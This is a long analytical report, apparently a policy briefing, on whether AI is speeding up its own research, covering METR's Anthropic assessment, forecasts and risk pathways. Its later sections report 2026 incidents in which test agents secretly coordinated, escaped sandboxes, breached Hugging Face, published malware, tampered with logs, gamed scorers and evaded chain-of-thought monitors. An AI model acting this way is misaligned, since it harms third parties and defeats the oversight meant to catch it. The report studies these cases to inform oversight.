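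If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the pace of overall progress takes more than doubling the pace of research. Suppose that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growing training compute, and that this half continued at the same rate. For total progress to become 1.9 times as fast, progress from algorithms, data and everything else would have to become 2.8 times as fast. The one-half is invented, but for any substantial share, progress from these other sources must have sped up by a factor of more than 1.9 if the growth of compute did not speed up.

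Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at a gain in research productivity of 15% (or perhaps 7%) for each extra point on the capabilities index. Anthropic's index had been rising by about 15 points a year, so 1.9 times that rate is about 29 points a year. If, under the same invented split, AI's share of the acceleration made the part of progress that does not depend on training compute about 2.4 times as fast, the gain would be about 3% per point. Even if productivity had risen twelvefold in that year, more than the staff claimed, the gain would be about 9% per point.

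On these numbers, the loop is strong enough to speed up progress but probably not to keep progress accelerating without more people and chips. The calculation assumes that Anthropic's index and Epoch's have comparable scales and that an increase in research effort produces an equal increase in pace. If extra effort is less effective than that, effort must have grown more than 3% per point to produce the acceleration METR measured. The result could also change quickly, since the latest models may be adding more per point than the year's average.

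### Whether something will slow it down

METR did not see evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Anthropic's records apparently do not show chips holding back progress at today's level of automation, which bears on the objection that extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips.

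However, METR has little confidence in this finding. Its view of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. The finding is also about whether progress can continue, so a bottleneck could still stop the pace from rising much further. METR sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate more, but says it may have missed something important.

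METR also says its estimate of the acceleration could be too low, because some growth rates have risen again recently, companies will automate more research tasks, and Anthropic's index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The estimate could be too high if METR has underrated causes other than AI.

The estimate could also be too high because the index mostly contains tasks that a computer program or a language model can easily score, a limitation that Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani of the Associated Press report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Much real work is messier and harder to define, and in the controlled tests, agents did far better when they had a reliable score. A company's models could therefore improve twice as fast on the index without improving twice as fast at choosing research questions or judging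 results. People still choose the research questions, so the index may exaggerate progress towards replacing them.

METR's baseline is another possible weakness. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. This problem affects the estimate of 1.4 less because that estimate includes other companies' models.

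### The trend in public models

The best score across all companies on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen much more steadily. According to Epoch's September 2026 figures, it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It went from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. If the whole field had doubled its pace in October 2025, the score would have risen by close to 30 points over those thirteen months instead of 17.

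Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) did find an earlier acceleration. It fitted different curves to past results on four measures of capability and checked which curve best predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People developed this approach when AI did far less of the research. Because one good idea can accelerate capabilities, METR's estimate of AI's share matters as much as its estimate of speed.

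Several things could reconcile the steady public trend with METR's finding. Epoch's index includes only released models, while METR included models that were still internal. Epoch's index also tracks the leading model from any company, so a company that started behind can speed up for a while without setting a new record. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, guesses that Anthropic's index also contains more coding and agent work, and Epoch's more mathematics. If he is right, progress has sped up most in the skills that AI research uses, which is where a feedback loop would first show up.

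By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold throughout. The total grew faster because Anthropic made up an increasing share of it. Accelerating industry revenue is therefore poor evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

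### Naam's critique

Ramez Naam objects to drawing any conclusions about research from benchmarks. In his September 2026 post, he read OpenAI's data on real research tasks as showing little improvement over the year. His November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also uses data from Google. Tests such as METR's time horizon need tasks that a grader can clearly mark as success or failure, and Naam argues that this requirement selects for tidy work and makes AI look better than it is at real jobs.

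Naam's main evidence is the length of the real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than projected by METR's trend or by AI 2027, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress. Naam says the gap is widening. He accepts that current systems are impressive, but thinks forecasters should replace projections from benchmarks with data on how companies use AI.

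This is good evidence against using benchmark time horizons to predict when AI will take over long research projects. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic, because Naam looks at how long a task AI can complete, while METR looks at how fast a company's models improve. An agent that can finish only short tasks may still speed up a research team that has many of them to hand over.

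The data also come from different companies. Naam uses few figures from Anthropic because Anthropic has published less detailed data than OpenAI or Google. OpenAI's systems could be improving slowly at real tasks while Anthropic's research speeds up, although it would be odd for leading companies with similar tools to differ greatly for long. Someone who thinks METR's estimate is too high can reasonably cite OpenAI's records as the closest thing to a second measurement.

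### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

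The public therefore sees the conclusion but only some of the reasons for it. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question. It also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. So publishing that evidence probably would not settle the matter for either side.

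McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His second reason has some force, since publishing the most effective ways to speed up AI research could worsen the risk METR was studying. But it applies only to publication, and a regulator could read the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand it.

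Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November, possibly in the largest such sale ever. This gave it mixed incentives, because rapid progress may attract investors but also regulators, if the company seems unable to control the pace. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR needs that access for future work, so it has some reason to avoid a quarrel with them. Still, it published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for slower progress.

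AI companies still choose whether to allow outside measurement. CSET argues that collecting existing indicators more systematically, and adding new ones, could give a much clearer picture of automated research. The METR assessment shows that such data exist and that an outside team can analyse them in about three months. But it covers only one company, which agreed to take part and decided what the public could read, so it gives little information about the pace at OpenAI, Google or other companies.

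### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already criticised Anthropic's account of automated research before the November assessment. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

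Much of that evidence came from a survey about how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and their wording could affect the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the original report alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields.

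The review's most important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. Half a year later, METR estimated that such an acceleration was happening. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of Anthropic's planned changes, repeated the criticism. It also noted that neither the report nor the review covered the more capable Mythos Preview, so a reassuring conclusion about one model no longer applied to Anthropic's best one.

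In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. One reason, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), was that the company's models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Such tests can support a claim of safety only while models fail them, so the company has to show that the risk is low in some other way, such as by measuring the speed of its own research.

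In November, METR compared the public version of this report, available in August, with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL. If a rule takes effect at a certain speed of AI research, the regulator will therefore need the private figures, or an auditor who has seen them.

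McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of its research "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands in relation to its safety policy. Anthropic does not appear to have released it yet.

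## What researchers and forecasters expect

METR's measurement covers the past year at one company. Policymakers also need to know whether the feedback loop will get stronger, and for that they depend on forecasts and expert opinion. Most published forecasts are instead about when AI will match people at nearly everything.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Two earlier studies on automated AI research interviewed eight and five people.

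The team invited 182 researchers. Of the 25 who accepted, seven had written relevant papers and eight had taken part in relevant conference workshops. The team found the other ten through recommendations from earlier participants and contacts made at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

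Sources differ on how many participants considered automated research a serious risk. In the summary of Field and colleagues' paper, 20 of the 25 named it as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives 14 of 25, a figure taken from the first paper's chart of how participants ranked the risk. Field and colleagues had Claude sort the transcripts for their charts and let it mark views as unclear, which may explain part of the gap. The number is therefore best reported as between 14 and 20 of 25. The paper's figures on secrecy also differ. In the summary, 17 of 25 participants expected the best research systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use by companies or governments, while in the main text, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep them internal.

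By either count, a majority of participants were worried, but about something broad. The interviewers asked about AI systems "able to meaningfully contribute" to the development of leading models, a description that Claude already fits. They did not ask for a probability in any of their 14 core questions. The most common worry, in 18 interviews, was that automated research would amplify every other AI risk. In 17, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, although technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

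Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought automated research would take conceptual breakthroughs. Company staff said that their leaders encourage discussion of self-improvement, while one academic said that people who raise it risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Participants were split on red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if crossed. One objection was that a precise limit, such as a benchmark score, gradually becomes a poor measure of the danger, while a vague one is hard to enforce. Another was that a limit set too early could block useful work and one set too late would achieve nothing. Almost all participants, including people who disagreed about the risk itself, favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory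 reports on how far a company has automated its research.

### Which forecasts concern the loop

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked about general AI, meaning AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists.

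This forecast bears only indirectly on self-improvement. AI research is a mainly non-physical occupation, so AI that meets the definition should be able to do most of it. But AI could automate AI research many years earlier, while it is a poor lawyer or psychotherapist. The panel's date is therefore closer to a latest date for automated AI research than to a best guess.

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, has a similar problem. Its question on the first general AI system requires, among other things, that a robot can assemble a model car. AI software could improve itself for years without meeting that condition.

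Ajeya Cotra of METR has proposed a milestone that is more useful here, called AI research parity. A company reaches it when it would lose less by dismissing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. People might still contribute something, but AI would contribute more. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses this milestone in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026). He also forecasts full automation, which he defines as the point where dismissing everyone would slow research by only about 5%.

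| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Bearing on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | General AI, on the definition above | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 | Indirect |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | First general AI system | October 2032 | Indirect |
| Cotra | AI research parity | Median early 2030 | Direct |
| Greenblatt | AI research parity | 30% by the end of 2028; median early 2031 | Direct |
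| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | About 26% by the end of 2028 | Direct |
| Greenblatt | Time from parity to AI that beats top experts in every important field of research done remotely | Median about 1.75 years, if parity comes before 2035 | Direct: concerns speed after automation |

The last row gives the rarest kind of forecast and the most relevant, because it concerns what happens once AI does most of the research. Subtracting one median date from another is an easy way to get this forecast wrong. Greenblatt's median dates for the two milestones are about 3.5 years apart, twice the gap he expects, because each stage has a small chance of taking very long, and these chances add up and push the later median further back.

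Greenblatt's forecasts mostly ignore the possibility that governments act aggressively to slow AI down. This helps legislators, because the forecasts describe roughly what would happen without new restrictions.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts an earlier step, an "Automated Coder" that could take over the programming. Its simplest model in mid-2026 started from how much AI speeds up coding today and assumed that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles at regular intervals, so the forecast date depends on the estimate of today's speed-up. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, used a speed-up of 2, a gain of 1. He considered 1.04 something like a lower bound, and one of his sources, a survey of Anthropic staff, averaged 4. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would delay the forecast date by between four and five doublings, and starting from 4 would bring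 it forward by about one and a half. If each doubling took six months (an invented figure), the dates for 1.04 and 4 would be about three years apart.

### How well earlier forecasts have done

Expert panels have tended to expect slower AI progress than has occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Some surveys are also out of date by the time they are published. AI Impacts published its latest survey of AI researchers in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

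Forecasters who follow the field closely have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Early in 2025, Greenblatt saw fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant AI agents completing eight-hour tasks with a 50% success rate by August, but this did not happen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate and roughly halved his probability of full automation within three years. Half a year later, after several models had exceeded his expectations, he almost doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15%.

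He also found that he had underestimated the time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected it to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to be about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. But he thinks AI systems' judgement is improving much more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. Forecasters will therefore tend to expect automated research too early if they look only at programming, and will underestimate how much programming alone can speed up if they look only at judgement.

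AI 2027 shows why it is hard to tell whether a scenario predicted faster progress than has occurred. Naam finds AI behind the scenario in the length of real tasks it completes, while Mowshowitz puts the speed-up of research at Anthropic several months ahead of it. Both can be right because they measure different things. The scenario's most dramatic claim, that AI would go from roughly human level to superintelligence during 2027, remains untested.

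### The forecast attributed to Greenblatt

Mowshowitz also writes that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If so, that forecast would look far too low next to METR's central estimate of 1.9, even though Greenblatt is one of the best-informed forecasters outside the companies.

The comparison is unfair in several ways. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt gave "1.15x or 1.2x" as his estimate for the start of April, not as a forecast for the year. He expected progress in 2026 to be a good deal faster than in 2025. His figure also covers only the effect of AI. METR's findings imply about 1.7 for that effect, or 1.3 with other companies' models included.

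Greenblatt estimated that AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive. He then reduced the figure in three steps, because engineering is only part of research labour, research also needs compute for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through similar steps in reverse. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so she estimates that about ten times the labour is needed, though this figure is very uncertain. Greenblatt helped her with the modelling.

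A rise from a 1.6-fold gain in engineering to a tenfold gain in all research labour within seven months would be extraordinary. Anthropic's newer internal models may explain some of it, but probably Greenblatt's April figure was too low, METR's estimate of the acceleration is too high, or Cotra's steps overstate how much labour the acceleration required. Lorica reports that some methods put the acceleration as low as 1.1, so the April figure may still be about right. The episode is better evidence that outsiders struggle to estimate uplift than that they always underestimate it.

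### "Experts disagree, so the probability is low"

Disagreement alone does not make a probability low. If half of a panel puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 5% and the other half puts it at 45%, someone with no reason to trust either half more should say 25%. The figure would be low only if nearly all the experts gave low figures or the sceptics had better evidence than the rest.

Some of the apparent disagreement also arises because experts are answering different questions. Someone who expects general AI in 2050 and someone who expects automated AI research in 2030 may not disagree. Field and colleagues found that researchers agreed that recursive improvement is possible but disagreed about when it would come and what to do about it.

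Other disagreements persist between people with the same data. For example, some METR staff reject Kwa's estimate of how productive Anthropic's researchers have become. Policymakers therefore can't count on more disclosure to produce a consensus. But such disagreement is a reason to forecast a wide range of outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with confidence that nothing will happen.

### "Company insiders are worried, so the probability is high"

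80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies call for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development. The number of signatures is evidence that concern is widespread in these companies. But it is very weak evidence of how likely the signatories think an intelligence explosion is, because someone would have good reason to sign whether they saw a 5% or a 60% chance of disaster.

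Selection effects weaken the inference, because neither the average opinion in the companies nor the average opinion in academia is a neutral starting point. Some interviewed researchers said that strong believers in advanced AI tend to leave academia for the companies. Academia has its own selection effect. One professor described scepticism as part of its culture, in which anyone who does not criticise seems to know too little. The interviews may also have attracted people who already took the subject seriously, since only 14% of those invited took part.

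Financial interest is harder to allow for because it gives companies reasons both to exaggerate and to understate. Interview participants suspected companies of exaggerating to impress investors, but alarming statements can also invite regulation. According to Cotra, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. A company can face lawsuits over misleading claims in such a filing, so this is better evidence than an executive's essay, although companies also list risks there to protect themselves.

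The best reason to give insiders extra weight is that they see evidence others cannot. METR's assessment partly tested this. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration but concluded from Anthropic's data that the pace had probably doubled. This suggests that insiders' belief in a speed-up comes from more than company culture.

Private evidence also has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how fast models are improving now. No company has reached full automation, so insiders have no data on what happens after it and have to use the same uncertain models as everyone else.

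### A range that a policymaker could defend

This section estimates the chance of an intelligence explosion that begins with the automation of AI research at a leading company by the end of 2028, assuming no new restrictions. The estimate needs two probabilities. No survey has measured either, so both ranges below are judgements based on the evidence.

The chance that a leading company fully automates its research by then could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Greenblatt's estimate of 26% is near the middle, but he gave it before METR's assessment. Cotra thinks that assessment points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. Agents' poor judgement and the slow growth in the real tasks they complete support the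 lower end of the range.

If AI research is automated, the chance that this compresses years of progress into months could be between 25% and 75%. Progress would tend to accelerate if r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, is above 1. Central estimates of r are above 1 but unreliable, and a shortage of compute for experiments could hold progress back. Even if each round of self-improvement yields less than the last, the first year could still produce several years of progress.

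Multiplying the two ranges gives 2.5% to 37.5%. For automation by the end of 2035, the first range might rise to between 30% and 80%, since Cotra's and Greenblatt's median dates for parity fall well before then. The result would then be between 7.5% and 60%.

Someone who puts the 2028 figure at 0.1% would have to believe, for example, that full automation by then has a 1% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10% chance of leading to an explosion. Very little of the evidence supports that much confidence. A figure of 90% would require near certainty about both steps, including one that nobody has observed. These percentages don't measure whether an explosion would do harm. They also exclude a large acceleration with people still directing the research, which METR thinks is probably already under way at Anthropic.

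## How self-improvement could cause harm and what the incidents of 2026 show

An intelligence explosion would bring both the benefits and the dangers of AI sooner. Chan and colleagues write that advances such as medical cures and atom-by-atom manufacturing might arrive years or decades earlier. Any delay would hurt patients who need those cures, so the case for slowing self-improvement depends on how it could cause harm and how likely that is. Chan and colleagues describe three ways it could cause harm and give reasons why each might not happen.

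### Dangers that arrive before the defences

Faster AI progress would leave less warning of dangerous capabilities. Governments would have less time to agree not to develop some of them, and everyone would have less time to prepare for cyberattacks, engineered diseases or job losses.

The harm depends on whether AI speeds up defences as much as threats. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both work mainly with software, so defenders might keep pace, although slow decisions in their organisations could hold them back. Keeping pace would be harder in biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer vaccines.

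Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous capability is five years away at today's pace, and that a defence against it needs one year of research and two years of manufacturing. The defence would be ready two years early. If AI progress and the defensive research both became ten times as fast but manufacturing did not speed up, the capability would arrive in six months and the defence would take just over two years.

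Society would have more time if AI became superhuman in only a few narrow fields at first, or if experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval still slowed technology down. Such delays would also slow an attacker who needs new laboratory work. They would protect less against hacking, which needs no laboratory and is one of the fields where Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman early.

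### Research that people no longer understand

As AI systems take over research, people have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to recognise them. A company could have other AI systems check the work, but nobody yet knows how to make such checks reliable. An AI system with goals its developers did not intend could then "poison" its successor's development, or escape from the company's computers and keep running elsewhere. Chan and colleagues think such a loss of control could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction.

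There is some evidence for the first steps. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI-written work could overwhelm reviewers long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar software library were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and were not significantly faster on average. Experienced researchers may keep skills they already have, but they also have to use them. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

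A missed fault in research code can end up in a trained model. Developers may then have to retrain the model to remove it, if they detect it at all.

Chan and colleagues also think AI could speed up safety research. People might then understand less of the code but have better tools for predicting what a model will do.

### A lead too large for others to check

Legislatures, courts, rival companies and foreign governments cannot restrain a powerful actor that can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them. In an intelligence explosion, a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might attack first. People with secret access to the best system could use it to manipulate key decision-makers. In the longer run, a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

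AI could cause harm in this way without disobeying anyone. A perfectly obedient system would be more useful to someone trying to seize power than one that might disobey.

The spread of AI technology could preserve the balance, and advances that favour defence could make it more stable. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are four months behind the best closed ones. But if progress became ten times as fast and open models stayed four months behind, that lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

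### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented incidents of 2026 concern oversight and control. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises to do individually and without internet access, but agents stuck on very hard exercises found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the main model involved was an unreleased research model, running without many of the safeguards on the company's public products.

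OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spend a total of six days on its premises examining the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

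Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but expected the scorer to reject it. OpenAI's version of the scorer would have accepted it, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part. Others tried to tamper with the records of their actions, though the investigators found that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security team received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day.

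OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents overloaded the server that held their messages. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board, and resumed testing. The agents had a new board by 8 July.

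OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this estimate, because the company limited the outside investigation to the agents' behaviour during one week. The investigators, who took no payment, did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies.

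### Breaches by Claude and a British test

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The instructions for these hacking exercises told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

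In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth breach, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the breaches. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure, because Claude had apparently taken real systems for part of the exercise. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software, which 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is Anthropic's account of its own models, although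 METR has agreed to investigate independently.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

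In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within an hour. Mistakes in the instructions made some exercises look impossible, which may have encouraged the agents to go beyond their task, but some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

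### Written reasoning that is harder to monitor

Investigators could work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face because the models write out much of their reasoning before they act. People supervising automated research could use this "chain of thought" in the same way, but it is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI's fuller documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decline "substantial".

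These results come from OpenAI's own tests, mostly ones in which it told the model to hide. OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. However, to the extent that the flags depend on a model's reasoning, a model that reveals less there will also receive fewer flags, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is real.

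Monitoring may get harder still if companies change how models are built. In its review of internal models from early 2026, METR considered monitoring likely to work because the best models could not reason at length without writing their reasoning down. Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers of the model several times before it produces any text. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer see any of a model's reasoning. A 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers had already called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo points out.

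### How far the incidents concern self-improvement

A self-improvement loop would run inside a company, and the incidents show how much can happen there without the company noticing. OpenAI's agents left their first message on 12 May, about ten weeks before the company understood what was happening. If research ran ten times as fast as now, ten weeks would bring almost two years of progress at today's pace. The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI does not report that they altered another model's training, but an AI system trying to corrupt its successor's training could use such access.

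Before the breach, METR had concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small operation without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or defend it against a determined effort to shut it down. The events of July broadly fit this assessment. METR also expected more robust operations to become much more plausible within months.

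However, none of the AI systems in these incidents was building a better AI system. The agents were trying to pass tests, and the same incidents could have happened at a company that never used AI for research. The immediate causes were familiar security failures, such as open connections, tests that nobody was watching and alerts that staff did not follow up. A general AI safety law could require companies to fix all of these.

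The incidents are poor evidence about how often agents misbehave in ordinary research work, because the models were instructed to break into computers and the testers had removed safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the exercise.

The incidents lower the estimate of how well people would control an intelligence explosion, because companies with strong reasons to watch their models failed to notice serious misbehaviour for weeks or months. They don't make an explosion more likely. These failures are a good argument for requiring companies to monitor internal systems and report incidents, whether or not the law mentions self-improvement, but a much weaker argument for limiting how much research AI may do.

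However, researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with stronger security controls. If they are right, safety also depends on how companies train their models, and with self-improvement, AI would do more of that training.

### Whether flaws would compound or disappear

According to an article in the National Law Review, one AI company, which the article does not name, has warned that misalignment could compound with each generation, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. A flawed model could contribute to this without intending harm, by writing poor training exercises for its successor or approving bad behaviour when it grades the successor's work.

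Inherited flaws compound only if models introduce new ones faster than developers remove them. Suppose a model has ten flaws, its successor inherits all of them, and the ten flaws lead the model to introduce five more. If developers find and remove 40% of the fifteen, nine remain, and the number shrinks with each generation. If they remove only 30%, an average of 10.5 remain, and the number grows. These figures are invented, but they show how a small loss of oversight could turn a shrinking number of flaws into a growing one. Flaws that make a model harder to monitor would be especially dangerous, since they would lower the share that developers find.

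The incidents provide some evidence that training can strengthen flaws. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their environment for ways to cheat, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent was supposed to recreate a program but instead exploited a security flaw to copy the original, and it received a high reward. This happened within the training of a single model, so it does not show that a flaw passes from one generation of models to the next.

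AI systems that check other AI systems can also repeat their mistakes. Anthropic tested new monitors on records of its incidents and found that those that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 breach, because they too accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. Other safeguards would have caught the breach, including monitors that can block actions as they happen.

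The best evidence that developers can correct flaws in their models comes from later Claude models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning has generally declined across its released models, and that adding more alignment exercises to training reduces it. These findings count against the idea that flaws inevitably grow with capability.

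But the decline has not been steady, since Mythos 5 was an outlier, and 30% is still a high rate. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not predict how they would treat real systems. Anthropic had also been too optimistic before. In July it was somewhat encouraged that an internal research model had stopped its attack on realising that the target was real, but when researchers later re-ran the episode from different points, the model usually continued.

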